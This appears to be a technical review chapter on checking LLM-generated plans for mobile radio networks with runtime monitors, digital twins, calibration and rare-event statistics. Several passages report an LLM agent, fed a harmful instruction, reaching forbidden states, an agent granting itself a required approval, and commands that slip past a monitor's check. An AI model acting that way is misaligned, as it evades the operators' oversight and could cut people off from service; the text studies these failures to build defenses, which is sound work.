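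A network can become unsafe despite correct measurements if its fallback is too weak. Al-Eryani also simulated a genuine increase in demand, which the monitor measured accurately and responded to at the right time. The fallback kept the network safe with two additional sessions per period in one cell but failed with five. An operator therefore has to state the largest load its fallback can handle, just as it states the floor for each protected service.

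### Rules about sequences of commands

The limits in xTRUCE concern the current action and the one before it. Some safety rules depend on events further back. An operator might require that cell A go off the air only if a measurement has confirmed the coverage of cell N within the previous ten minutes. In temporal logic, this is

G(sleep_A → O_{≤10} confirmed_N),

where O_{≤10} p means that p was true at some time in the last ten minutes. The rule refers only to the past, so a monitor that keeps a record of events can decide immediately whether to allow the sleep command.

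Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a monitor for rules of this kind. It records every command and result in a single stream of events, and checks the order and timing of events, the places that an action affects, and the content of any text. Before a command runs, the monitor applies it to a "shadow" copy of its model of the world, and allows the command only if the resulting state breaks no rule. If the only evidence against a command is a suspicious phrase in a text, the monitor can refer the decision to a person instead of refusing the command.

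The experiments covered military medical evacuation, military supplies and the handling of personal data, so they are only indirect evidence about wireless networks. In the evacuation tests, a simpler monitor that checked each command on its own missed six of nine forbidden sequences and refused three of nine legitimate ones. The full monitor stopped all nine forbidden sequences and refused none of the legitimate ones. The researchers designed both the sequences and the rules, which probably made the monitor's task easier.

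In a larger simulation with 400 missions, a scripted planner that did not know the rules broke them in 77% of the missions without the monitor and in none with it. With the monitor, the share of completed missions fell from 100% to 85%. In the missions that failed, no permitted destination was within reach, so blocking them was correct. In a mobile network, the equivalent would be a maintenance job that cannot go ahead because no neighbouring cell can cover the area.

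Kekatos and colleagues also tested a small LLM, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, with a harmful instruction added to its input. It reached a forbidden state in six of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. Without the harmful instruction, the monitor still refused an average of 4.6 commands per run. The LLM could respond with another plan, but each attempt takes time that a network may not have during an outage.

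The monitor added about five microseconds per event, a delay short enough even for xApps. But the shadow copy in these experiments duplicated a simulated world, so it predicted the effect of each command exactly. A monitor for a radio network would have to predict coverage and load from incomplete measurements, and its verdicts would be only as accurate as those predictions.

Refusing commands also does not help when a necessary command never arrives. A planner that puts B to sleep and never wakes it breaks no rule about past events, and Kekatos and colleagues' framework cannot express requirements about the future, such as a patient eventually reaching a hospital. A network would need a mechanism that acts on its own, such as a timer in the base station that wakes B at 6 a.m. unless B receives a valid instruction to stay asleep.

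### Commands that bypass the check

While testing the monitor, Kekatos and colleagues found three commands that could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check. The rule was correct but did not cover those commands. They also found that the agent could grant itself an approval that a rule required. They fixed this by recording who issued each approval and ignoring those from the agent.

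A plan can bypass a check in similar ways in a radio network. A village can lose coverage because a plan puts its cell to sleep, lowers the cell's power or tilts its antenna, and these commands may travel over different interfaces. xTRUCE checks only the control actions of xApps over E2, and the researchers leave conflicts between rApps to future work. The energy-saving plan described earlier puts B to sleep over O1, so xTRUCE would not check that command. An LLM planner with write access to the measurement record could also confirm N's coverage itself and then take A off the air.

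Kekatos and colleagues added a test that tries every command that can place a record, each time aiming for a forbidden location, and requires the monitor to refuse every attempt. An operator could test coverage the same way by listing every command, on every interface, that can remove service from an area, then trying each one in a test network where the safety rule forbids that removal. The list would need updating whenever a vendor adds a command or an rApp gains access to a new interface.

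## Simulating a plan before it is carried out

Before technicians take cell A off the air, the operator needs to know whether the neighbouring cell N can reach the farms that A normally serves. This depends on hills, trees, traffic and other transmitters, which formal models mostly leave out. A simulator can estimate the effect of switching off A before any command reaches the network. How far the operator can rely on that estimate depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the network does.

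### The simulation loop

Simulation in the loop means running each proposed plan in a simulator and using the result to accept, reject or revise it. With invented numbers, the maintenance plan might go through the loop as follows:

1. Software loads the network's current state into the simulator, including each cell's power and load and the positions of the phones.
2. It applies the LLM's plan to the simulated network. The first version raises N's power by 3 decibels and then takes A off the air.
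3. The simulator predicts the KPIs. At the most distant farm, N's signal comes out at −91 dBm.
4. Software compares the KPIs with the operator's thresholds. The signal has to be at least −90 dBm, so the plan fails.
5. Software returns the failure to the LLM with its place and size, which is 1 decibel too little at that farm.
6. The LLM raises N's power by 6 decibels instead. The simulator now predicts −88 dBm, and the plan passes.

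Decibels express ratios of power. Ten decibels are a factor of 10, and 3 decibels are about a factor of 2. The unit dBm gives power relative to one milliwatt, so −90 dBm is a trillionth of a watt.

The loop also needs a limit on the number of attempts and a safe outcome if no plan passes. In this example, A would stay on the air and the technicians would come back another night.

In a design from *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (2026), an LLM agent chooses energy-saving rApps and calls a digital-twin agent before deploying any of them. The twin tests each rApp with different settings, estimates service quality and energy use, and returns recommended settings to the LLM, so it helps write the plan as well as check it.

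A simulator can include effects that formal models usually omit. It could show that a ridge blocks N's signal, or that N's higher power interferes with phones in the next valley. It could also show data packets queuing at N once N carries the village's traffic, or the effect of a late bus bringing 40 more phones.

### Packet simulators, ray tracers and digital twins

A packet-level simulator such as ns-3 follows data packets through phones, queues and base stations. It is suited to questions about delay, load and the order of events, and *VeraRAN* used a version of it to replay plans. The survey *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) mentions GenoNet, a platform that runs radio-network experiments with several agents in ns-3. Packet-level simulators usually simplify the radio environment.

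A ray tracer such as NVIDIA's Sionna RT calculates how radio waves travel through a three-dimensional map of a particular place. It predicts signal strength but does not model queues.

Either kind of simulator can be the basis of a digital twin, which is updated with measurements from a real network. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) uses a packet-level simulator, and *Automatic Network Planning with Digital Radio Twin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Sionna RT.

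The tools differ greatly in speed. OpenTwin's simulator took about 123 seconds to simulate eight seconds of a network with four cells and six phones. At that rate, two hours of maintenance would take about 31 hours to simulate. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, doubling both the cells and the phones made a run about 4.4 times as long. An operator would therefore have to simulate only a few critical minutes or use a simpler model. Ray tracing is much quicker. In *AIRMap*, Saeizadeh, Tehrani-Moayyed and colleagues (2026) used it to map one transmitter's signal in about 0.27 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. They also trained a neural network that imitates the ray tracer and runs in 4 milliseconds, with a typical error below 4 decibels. This error is measured against the ray tracer's output, so it does not include the ray tracer's own errors.

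OpenTwin avoids the delay by not running a full simulation for each decision. When an xApp requests that a busy cell be put to sleep, OpenTwin checks the request in microseconds with a short formula. The formula assumes that the cell's traffic moves to its least-loaded neighbour and that signal quality drops by a fixed amount. In the maintenance example, such a formula could be badly wrong, because the least-loaded neighbour might not reach the farms.

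### Fidelity for a stated KPI, place and time

*Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) defines twin fidelity as how accurately the twin represents the physical network. A single fidelity figure for the whole twin is too vague for checking a plan. Accuracy should be given for a specific KPI, place and period. For example, the twin might predict N's outdoor signal strength at the farms to within 4 decibels for 90% of measurements in June, when the trees are in leaf.

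A simulation's error differs between KPIs. Zhang and colleagues compared OpenTwin with a separately written 5G software system in which only the radio channel was artificial. In steady conditions, the average error was 0.23% for the number of active phones and 4.90% for the volume of data. When traffic changed suddenly, the average errors rose to about 10–20%, partly because one cell was nearly idle, so small differences became large percentages.

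A twin can also match a typical value and miss the variation around it. In *Calibrating the Digital Twin Channel*, Tarafder, Oyekola and colleagues (2026) modelled delay spread on an indoor industrial link at 95 gigahertz, a much higher frequency than today's mobile networks use. Delay spread measures how far apart in time the reflected copies of a signal arrive. The ray tracer gave nearly the same value every time because nothing in its scene moved. The real values varied widely, which the researchers attribute to effects such as noise and timing errors in the radio equipment. An industrial control link may fail in its worst moments, so a simulator that reproduces only the typical case could miss those failures.

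Matching today's KPIs is also limited evidence that a simulator will predict a plan's effects correctly, because many different settings produce the same KPIs. OpenTwin estimates the simulator's settings from the network's measurements and then searches for settings that fit better. In one test, the search reduced the mismatch in KPIs from 18.9% to 10.3%, but only about four of the eleven numerical settings moved closer to their true values. The estimate of buffer size, for example, was wrong by more than 100% on average, because the buffers never filled and their size had no visible effect. A plan that moves a whole village's traffic to one cell might fill the buffers for the first time, and the wrong setting would then make the prediction inaccurate.

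### How ray tracing predicts a signal

A ray tracer starts from a map of the terrain and buildings, the material of each surface, and the position and shape of the antennas. It finds the paths by which radio waves can travel from the transmitter to the receiver, either directly or after reflecting off surfaces and bending around edges. For each path, it calculates a strength A_n and a delay τ_n. The channel at frequency f is the sum over all paths,

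H(f) = Σ A_n e^(−j2πfτ_n),

where j is the imaginary unit, and the received power is proportional to |H(f)|².

The exponential term gives each path's phase, which is its position in the wave's cycle. Two equally strong paths deliver four times the power of one if they arrive in phase, but they cancel if they arrive half a cycle apart. At 3.75 gigahertz, the wavelength is 8 centimetres, so two paths that reinforce each other would cancel if one were 4 centimetres longer. Misplacing a wall by 2 centimetres can change a reflected path by that much. *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats phase errors as a separate problem that correcting the materials cannot solve.

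Larger errors come from objects that the map omits. *Bridging Simulation and Measurements through Ray-Launching Analysis* (Long, Fellan and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated and measured signal power at 168 positions on a hilly, wooded campus in Kaiserslautern. Without trees, the root-mean-square error was 43.4 decibels, and every simulated signal was too strong. Adding the trees as solid blocks reduced the error to 9.9 decibels. The map also put all the buildings on level ground, which created a false signal path over a roof. Removing that path by hand reduced the error to 7.5 decibels.

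A simulation also needs accurate antenna locations and orientations. In *On the Limitations of Ray-Tracing for Learning-Based RF Tasks in Urban Environments*, Manukyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2025) compared Sionna RT with measurements from 1,664 devices in central Rome and found these two factors decisive. Adjusting them in the simulation improved the correlation between simulated and measured signals by 5% to 130%, depending on the base station. An operator should know where its own antennas are, but its records may be out of date after a storm or a repair.

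In *Quantifying System Level KPI Deviations of Sionna RT*, Rauf, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) tested how such errors affect a working 5G connection. They measured the radio channel at 20 positions in a small laboratory and simulated it at the same positions in Sionna RT. They then fed each version of the channel into a device that imitates a radio channel, connected between a real 5G base station and a phone module. Only the channel changed, so differences in the KPIs came from the ray tracer's errors.

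The errors were high around the cupboards and under the table. The simulation treated thin plywood as ordinary wood, ignored the table's metal legs and replaced PVC with plasterboard. The error was also high at one position 35 centimetres in front of the transmitter, where the antenna's standard radiation pattern starts to break down. The pattern becomes reliable beyond a distance of about

R_0 = 2D²/λ,

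where D is the width of the antenna and λ is the wavelength. For the 12.4-centimetre antenna in the experiment, R_0 was 34 centimetres. For an antenna one metre across, it would be about 22 metres at the same frequency, so the effect could matter in a factory hall or near a rooftop site. Rauf and colleagues present the errors as coloured maps without averages, so the study identifies causes better than it measures the overall gap.

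### Calibration and the error that remains

Calibration uses measurements from the real network to correct a simulator. One method adjusts the simulator's inputs. In the notation of Ruah and colleagues, software searches for the unknown material properties ρ that make the simulated channels Ĥ(ρ) match the measured channels H most closely on average. Newer ray tracers can calculate how a small change in each property affects the result, which makes the search practical.

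Li and colleagues applied this method to 127 buildings on a campus in Nebraska, using 1,494 measurements of a 5G signal. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the mean squared error had fallen by only 8.98%, to 113.78. The typical error fell from about 11.2 decibels to 10.7. They measured the improvement on the same data they used for the adjustment, so the error in new places could be larger. They attribute the remaining error to many causes besides materials, including simplifications in the simulator and losses in the equipment.

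Even this small correction led software that used the twin to choose very different sites for five new base stations. Before calibration, the twin also predicted about 10% better performance. Li and colleagues did not build the stations, so it is unknown which sites would have worked better.

A simpler method corrects the simulator's output. Saeizadeh and colleagues drove a receiver around part of Northeastern University's campus in Boston and recorded a signal at 933 megahertz. Even at its most detailed settings, Sionna RT's predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with the measurements. The researchers then corrected their neural network's predictions P with

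P_cal = aP + b,

and chose a and b to fit 20% of the measurements. They tested the result in separate parts of the campus. The median error fell to about 5%, compared with more than 50% for the ray tracer. Using 80% of the measurements reduced it only to 3.57%.

This correction fixes predictions that are too strong or too weak overall. It cannot add the signal shadow of a building missing from the simulation, because it applies the same adjustment everywhere. If predictions and measurements are only weakly related, the best fit has a small *a*, which moves all predictions towards the average measurement. The 5% figure is therefore good evidence about the general signal level but weaker evidence about the signal at any particular farm.

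| Study | Compared quantity | Error before correction | Error after correction | Tested on other data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Signal power, 168 positions | 43.4 dB | 7.5 dB | No |
| Li and colleagues | Signal power, 1,494 positions | About 11.2 dB | About 10.7 dB | No |
| Saeizadeh and colleagues | Signal loss along a campus route | Median above 50% | Median about 5% | Yes, in separate areas |
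| Zhang and colleagues | Several KPIs, with software in place of the real network | Medians of 14.4–34.9% | Medians of 2.7–6.5% | Yes, by predicting the next value |

The percentages do not convert directly into decibels, so the rows are not a ranking. OpenTwin's low errors are for predicting the next value of a KPI that the twin has just observed, which is easier than predicting the effects of a plan.

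The AIRMap results again depend on the KPI. In a system simulator, the calibrated model's errors in data efficiency and in the share of faulty data blocks were close to zero, but on Colosseum, a large radio emulator, its error in received signal strength was 8.86 decibels. A phone on Colosseum could not connect at all with the channels that the uncalibrated models predicted, so a planner that relied on those models would have predicted an outage where the real channel gave service.

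### A few decibels near a threshold

An error of a few decibels matters little when a signal is far above the threshold, but near the threshold it can change whether a plan is accepted. In the maintenance example, suppose the operator set the threshold at −90 dBm so that people could also call from inside the farmhouse. If the simulator's map lacks a row of trees and it therefore overestimates N's signal at the farm by 6 decibels, the accepted plan delivers −94 dBm instead of the predicted −88. Phones outdoors can often still connect at that level. With an accurate map, however, the loop would have rejected the plan.

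An error of 6 decibels is smaller than the typical remaining errors in the two campus studies that measured error in decibels. If the simulator's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 7.5 decibels, the simulator has about a 30% chance of accepting this plan.

The loop makes such cases more likely. The LLM receives feedback on how far its plan fell short and may change the plan just enough to pass, so accepted plans tend to end up near the threshold. Trying many plans in the same simulator also favours plans whose performance the simulator overestimates.

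The operator could require a safety margin. Under the same assumptions, the simulated signal would have to exceed the threshold by about 12.3 decibels to limit the chance of wrongly accepting a place where the real signal is just below the threshold to 5%. N would have to transmit with 17 times the power to gain that much, which may be impossible and would increase interference elsewhere. Many safe plans would also fail the check because of the margin. Better measurements at the farms would allow a smaller one.

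Zhang and colleagues let the margin adjust itself. OpenTwin surrounds each prediction with a range of plausible outcomes and approves an action only if the whole range is safe. After each decision, it updates the width q of the range:

q_(t+1) = max{0, q_t + γ(err_t − α)}.

Here err_t is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, α is the share of misses the operator tolerates, and γ sets how fast the range adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, each miss widens the range by 0.9 percentage points and each hit narrows it by 0.1. The width therefore settles at a level where about one outcome in ten falls outside the range. In the long run, the share of decisions that approve an unsafe action cannot exceed α, however poor the predictions are.

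In tests, OpenTwin approved unsafe actions much less often than the limit allowed, but it was also cautious about safe ones. Even with α = 0.3, it approved only 47% of the safe actions in an energy-saving test and achieved about 40% of the possible savings. A long-run limit is also poorly suited to emergency calls, because it allows some failures and does not protect any particular farm on any particular night.

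### When a twin goes out of date

A digital twin that was accurate in March may be wrong in June because trees have grown leaves, a builder has put up a crane or people have changed their habits. Engineers call this drift. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes validation, which measures a model's accuracy against known results, from drift detection, which looks for lasting changes since validation. Detectors based on prediction errors may react late, because the errors can grow only after the network has changed.

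The obvious remedy is to update the twin often, but *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* points out that updates compete with users' traffic for capacity. *Energy-Driven Evaluation of Network Digital Twinning Applied to mmWave Beam Management* (2026) tests updates at fixed intervals, after particular events, when a KPI crosses a threshold, and by a combination of interval and threshold. For a safety check, it would help to record the time since the twin's last update alongside every verdict.

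OpenTwin adds up evidence of drift over time and rebuilds the twin when the evidence passes a limit. This makes false alarms less likely than repeating an ordinary statistical test at every measurement, which will eventually raise one by chance. In simulations of 5,000 measurements without drift, the repeated test raised a false alarm in 51% of cases and OpenTwin's method in 2.3%. Large changes triggered an alarm after 2.5 measurements on average, but small ones took about 69. A slow change, such as growing leaves, could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

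A detector also needs measurements from the conditions that the plan will create. N may never have transmitted at the higher power, and phones at the farms normally use A. The twin's prediction for N could therefore be badly wrong even if its predictions for normal operation are accurate.

In *Agentic AI-RAN*, He, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose that when the twin's KPIs differ from the live ones by more than a threshold, a network controller that uses an LLM should make smaller changes, rely only on live observations and tighten its safety limits. It would start using the twin again once conditions are stable.

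For the maintenance plan, this could mean raising N's power by 1 decibel at a time while A is still on the air. Phones at the farms would report N's signal after each step, and A would go off only once that signal was good enough. This replaces the uncertain prediction with a measurement at little risk, because the operator can raise N's power gradually and reverse the change. It would help less with a plan whose first step removes coverage, or at a farm where nobody has a phone switched on.

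He and colleagues did not test how well this response works. Their simulation had 12 cells and 20 users and calculated signals as if they travelled through empty space, without buildings or hills. Removing the twin had a moderate effect on average and a larger one in rare conditions such as sudden crowds. Operators also have the fewest measurements from these rare conditions to calibrate a twin.

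### From the twin to a real network

Few, if any, published experiments up to late 2026 have tested an LLM's plan in a digital twin and then carried out the same plan on a real radio network. A study by He and colleagues combined an LLM with a twin, but only in simulation. In the robot-dog experiment, Ngo and colleagues' LLM changed the settings of real base stations, but a person approved the changes and no twin was used to predict their effect.

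OpenTwin uses a digital twin to check proposals before they are carried out, although the proposals do not come from an LLM. Zhang and colleagues connected a real 5G base station to a commercial phone module through a device that weakens the signal by a chosen amount. They required a data rate of at least 30 megabits per second and used the twin to test whether different amounts of weakening would meet this requirement. The twin accepted 0 to 30 decibels and rejected 35 and 40.

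The researchers then bypassed the check and tried the refused settings. At 40 decibels, the data rate fell below the limit, so the refusal was correct. At 35 decibels, it stayed just above the limit, so the twin had refused a safe action. This mistake would have gone unnoticed without the extra runs, so a trial of an LLM planner would also have to carry out some rejected plans, in a test network where a failure cannot hurt anyone.

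The experiment connected one base station to one device by cable, so it left out interference, movement and terrain. The researchers also found that one open-source 5G system could report success for a command sent over E2 even though its scheduler had not changed. If an operator then compares a twin's prediction with the network's response, the twin may seem wrong only because the plan never took effect. The operator therefore has to confirm that the scheduler changed before using the result to judge or recalibrate the twin.

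## How much a number of simulated runs can prove

Even a simulator that matched the network perfectly would show only what happened in the runs engineers tried. A plan that passes all of them may still fail in others. More clean runs lower the upper limit on how often the plan is likely to fail, but that limit falls slowly, so it takes many runs to show that failures are rare.

### No failures in n runs

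Suppose each run of a plan fails with an unknown probability p, and the runs are independent. The probability that all n runs succeed is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, an operator can say with 95% confidence that the plan fails in fewer than 1% of runs. The 95% describes the test. If the plan failed in 1% or more of runs, fewer than one in 20 such 300-run tests would come out clean.

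The operator needs about 300,000 clean runs to support a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 runs. Safety standards often state limits per hour instead. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, T clean hours support a limit of about 3/T per hour, so supporting a limit of one dangerous failure in ten million hours takes about 30 million clean hours, or 3,400 years. Simulation may not make this practical, because at the speed of OpenTwin's simulator, one computer would need more than 50,000 years to simulate 30 million hours of even a small network.

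One failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n. If the LLM changes the plan after a failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different plan.

### The 540 clean epochs of xTRUCE

In the radio test of *xTRUCE*, the runtime safety filter, no action broke the modelled limits in 540 epochs. If the epochs were independent, this would put the probability of an unsafe action below about 0.55% per epoch. Each epoch lasts a tenth of a second, so an hour contains 36,000 of them, and the test alone is compatible with about 200 unsafe actions an hour.

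The safety claim must therefore rest on the proof and its assumptions. The 54 seconds of radio operation are better suited to finding programming mistakes. A bug that produced an unsafe action in 1% of epochs would have had a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once. But a clean result cannot reveal a mistake in the limits themselves, such as a wrong figure for the data rate of one resource block.

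The epochs were also probably not independent, because the devices and their surroundings stay much the same from one tenth of a second to the next. The simulations have the same problem, because the 600 epochs at each hallucination level came from 20 simulated networks, each generated from its own random seed. If the layout of a network largely determines whether its epochs are safe, the test is closer to 20 independent runs than to 600. The upper limit would then be about 14% of networks instead of 0.5% of epochs.

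### Why rare radio failures are hard to sample

In a deep fade, the copies of a signal that arrive by different paths nearly cancel each other. The Rayleigh model is a standard description of places where no single path dominates. In this model, the probability that the received power falls below a fraction x of its average is

1 − e^(−x) ≈ x, for small x.

A fade to a thousandth of the average power (30 decibels) affects about one independent measurement in 1,000, and a fade of 50 decibels affects about one in 100,000. If a link fails only when a fade reaches 50 decibels, nine out of ten tests with 10,000 measurements will show no failure.

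Real fades also come in groups. In *Wireless Channel Modeling Based on Extreme Value Theory for Ultra-Reliable Communications*, Mehrnia and Coleri (2020) measured a 60-gigahertz link inside a car's engine compartment. They took about a million samples in 30 minutes while the car stood still, climbed a ramp and drove on asphalt and stone. One very weak sample usually followed another, so a million samples can contain far fewer than a million independent chances of a deep fade. In one of their two methods, they therefore treated each group of weak samples as a single event and kept only its lowest value.

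Engineers also rarely know the shape of the distribution's tail, the part that describes rare values. They usually fit a standard curve to all the data and extend it to rarer events. Most samples lie in the middle of the distribution and determine the fit, so the curve can be badly wrong in the tail. *Delivering Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Communications via Statistical Radio Maps* (2022) finds that the error is small for events with a probability of about 1 in 100 but unacceptable at 1 in 100,000, and that more samples do not help. In Mehrnia and Coleri's data, the extended curves overestimated or underestimated deep fades depending on which samples the researchers used for the fit.

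Extreme value theory fits a curve to the rare values alone. If X is the depth of a fade and u is a high threshold, then for many distributions

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + κy/σ)^(−1/κ),

where engineers estimate κ and σ from the fades deeper than u. With this method, Mehrnia and Coleri judged 200,000 samples sufficient to describe the tail, when events with a probability of one in a million would otherwise need a million samples or more. Their criterion was that estimates from resampled data became statistically well behaved. This is reasonable evidence that the estimate is stable for that car, but not that the curve holds for fades much deeper than any in the data.

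The tutorial *Statistical Tools and Methodologies for Ultrareliable Low-Latency Communications* (2022) notes that the data must already contain some rare events and that the theory assumes stable conditions. *EVT-Based Generative AI for Tail-Aware Channel Estimation* (2026) further reduces the number of real measurements needed by using generative AI to add artificial extreme values. These values can make an estimate steadier, but they add no independent information about the real tail.

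### How many measurements an ultra-reliable link needs

Ultra-reliable low-latency communication refers to links with delays of around a millisecond and a permitted packet loss of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *A Statistical Learning Approach to Ultra-Reliable Low Latency Communication* (Angjelichinoski, Trillingsgaard and Popovski, 2018) examines how many measurements the sender on such a link needs before it can choose a safe data rate. A higher rate needs a stronger signal, and an outage occurs when the signal is too weak for the chosen rate.

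A sender that knows nothing about the distribution of signal strength can measure the channel n times and choose the highest rate that the weakest measurement would support. The average probability of an outage is then 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. To reach a target outage probability ε, the sender needs about 1/ε measurements, or a million for a target of one in a million. With fewer measurements, no data rate above zero meets the target.

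This result is an average over all the sets of measurements the sender might have collected. It suits a moving vehicle that measures the channel again before each transmission. A factory might measure once and use the result for months, so it needs confidence in that particular set. The probability that the chosen rate misses the target is then (1 − ε)^n, the same expression as for n clean runs. Reaching 95% confidence therefore takes about 3/ε measurements. Angjelichinoski and colleagues found in numerical tests that a confidence requirement increased the number of measurements almost tenfold.

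Knowing the distribution's shape saves nearly all of this effort. If the sender correctly assumes the Rayleigh model, fewer than ten measurements bring it close to the best possible rate under the average criterion. But if the assumption is wrong, the guarantee can fail badly. For one channel with more severe fading, Angjelichinoski and colleagues' approximation gives about 80 outages in 10,000 when the target is 1 in 10,000. More measurements would not correct this, because the sender would keep fitting the wrong curve. The paper also leaves out interference and equipment faults, which a check of a network plan would have to consider.

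### Making failures common in the simulator

Measuring a small probability takes more runs than setting an upper limit on it. About three billion runs without a failure would support a limit of one in a billion. Ghazal, Ben Rached and Al-Naffouri (2025) calculate in *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* that ordinary simulation needs 1.54 trillion runs to estimate a probability of that size to within 5%.

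Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If f(x) is the real probability of conditions x and f*(x) is their probability in the simulator, the estimate from N runs is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1_fail(x_i) · f(x_i)/f*(x_i),

where 1_fail is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a drone has two command links, and a plan fails only when both are in a deep fade. Each link independently fades with probability 1/1,000, so the true failure probability is one in a million. The simulator makes each link fade half the time. About a quarter of the runs then fail, and each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million. A quarter of that is one in a million, the correct answer. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 5% of the result. Ordinary simulation would need more than 300 million runs to reach the same precision.

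Ghazal and colleagues studied a receiver that combines the strongest signals from its several antennas. An outage can occur only if the signal at every antenna is below a certain level, and a formula gives the probability of that when the antennas are independent. The simulator can therefore generate only such cases, find the share that are outages and multiply it by the known probability. The researchers' own method narrows the cases further. They prove that the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy stays bounded as outages become rarer, though the method becomes less efficient when the direct signal path is strong.

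All these savings depend on knowing f. In the drone example, one crane might block both links at once. If it did so in one run out of 1,000, the plan would fail about 1,000 times as often as estimated, and more runs with independent fades would never reveal this. The altered conditions must also include every way the plan can fail. If a software restart can interrupt both links but the simulator never includes one, the estimate omits those failures. Both requirements are realistic for fades in a known type of channel, but listing the causes of failure and their probabilities may be the hardest part of checking a plan that changes several cells.

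### Keeping the best of 20 plans

The 3/n limit assumes that the operator chose the plan before the runs. In a simulation loop, the LLM may write 20 plans, and software keeps the one with the best result. If all 20 are equally good, it keeps the plan with the luckiest runs. For normally distributed noise, the highest of 20 results averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value.

In the maintenance example, suppose all 20 plans would give the most distant farm an average signal of −91 dBm, and random fading gives each simulated result a standard deviation of 2 decibels. The plan with the best result would appear to deliver about −87.3 dBm. The requirement is −90 dBm, so none of the plans is good enough, yet the chance that at least one passes in simulation is more than 99.9%.

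The remedy is to choose the plan first and then evaluate it in new runs with new random numbers. This plan would still pass a single new run 31% of the time, but it would pass on the average of 25 new runs only 0.6% of the time. If the LLM sees that the plan failed and tries again until another one passes, the new runs become part of the search, and the final evaluation has the same problem as the original selection.

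Alternatively, the operator can fix the maximum number of attempts in advance and adjust the upper limit on the failure probability to account for all of them. If the LLM may try up to 20 plans and each is tested on its own n new runs, a plan without failures gets an upper limit of about 6/n at 95% overall confidence, only twice the limit for a single attempt.

More runs reduce the error due to chance, but not the errors that all runs of one simulator share. If the simulator's map lacks a row of trees, the simulated signal at the farm will be too strong in every run, and averaging a million runs will give a precise but wrong answer. Correcting this kind of error requires measurements of the real signal.

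### Correcting many simulated results with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. The corrected average is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃_i) + (1/n) Σ (y_j − f(x_j)).

The first sum adds up the simulator's predictions f at N places. The second covers n other places where engineers have both a real measurement y_j and a prediction, so it estimates the simulator's average error.

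Suppose a digital twin predicts an average signal of −86 dBm over 1,000 random places around the farms. Technicians measure the signal at 25 other random places and find that it averages 3 decibels weaker than the twin predicts for those places. The corrected average is −89 dBm. If the twin's errors have a standard deviation of 4 decibels, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 decibels. If real signals have a standard deviation of 10 decibels from place to place, the margin from the 25 measurements alone would be about 4 decibels. The twin makes the estimate more precise, even though its average is wrong, because it predicts much of the variation between places.

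The measured places must be a random sample of the area. If technicians measure only from the road, they correct the twin's error only there. They also need measurements that nobody has used to calibrate the twin, since its errors tend to be unusually small at the places used for calibration. Ruah and colleagues, who use prediction-powered inference to train AI models for networks, describe a way to waste less data. Their method divides the measurements into groups, calibrates the twin on all but one group, estimates the error on the group left out, and repeats this for each group in turn.

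A corrected average may be wrong for any particular farm. Ruah and colleagues report a city simulation in which the twin was much less accurate where buildings blocked the direct path. There, a single correction for the whole area gave worse results than ignoring the twin, while separate corrections for blocked and unblocked places worked well everywhere. *Digital Twin-Assisted Measurement Design and Channel Statistics Prediction* (2026) likewise combines a few measurements with information about an area's layout from an uncalibrated twin.

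Rare failures remain hard to verify with prediction-powered inference. If the twin correctly predicts whether each of 25 test calls connects, then by the rule for clean runs it could still mispredict about 11% of calls. A few dozen measurements can correct the twin's estimate of an average signal level, but they cannot confirm a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

### Choosing a margin with a guarantee

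An operator often needs a yes-or-no rule, such as "approve a plan if the predicted signal exceeds the threshold by at least m decibels". Risk-controlling calibration chooses m from past cases in which both the prediction and the real result are known. For each m, let k(m) be the number of past plans that the rule would have approved although the real signal was too weak. A larger margin can only reduce this number. One version of the method, conformal risk control, takes the smallest m for which

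(k(m) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The probability that the rule wrongly approves the next plan is then at most α, averaged over the possible sets of past cases. This bound holds for any number of past cases and any twin, however poor, provided the next case comes from the same source as the past ones. A poor twin leads to a large margin and many refusals.

With 199 past cases and α = 5%, the margin may allow up to nine wrong approvals. If the operator wants 95% confidence in the particular margin chosen, the binomial calculation allows only four. For α = 1 in 100,000, the formula requires at least 99,999 past cases, even if none is a wrong approval. The same argument about ranks leads to Angjelichinoski and colleagues' result that about 1/ε measurements are needed.

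The limit α also caps unsafe approvals as a share of all proposed plans, not of approved plans. If the rule approves a fifth of the plans and α is 5%, up to a quarter of the approved plans could be unsafe. An operator worried about the plans that reach the network would need to set α lower to account for this.

The guarantee can fail if the network changes after calibration, because the twin's errors may grow and make the old margin too small. The error estimate in prediction-powered inference can become outdated in the same way. The guarantee can also fail if the planning process changes. For example, a new LLM may propose more ambitious plans, or the operator may calibrate the margin on single plans and then start choosing the best of 20.

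Recalibration requires new cases, which can be slow to collect. An operator that makes one coverage change a night would need more than six months to collect 199 cases, and by then the trees around the farms would have gained or lost their leaves.

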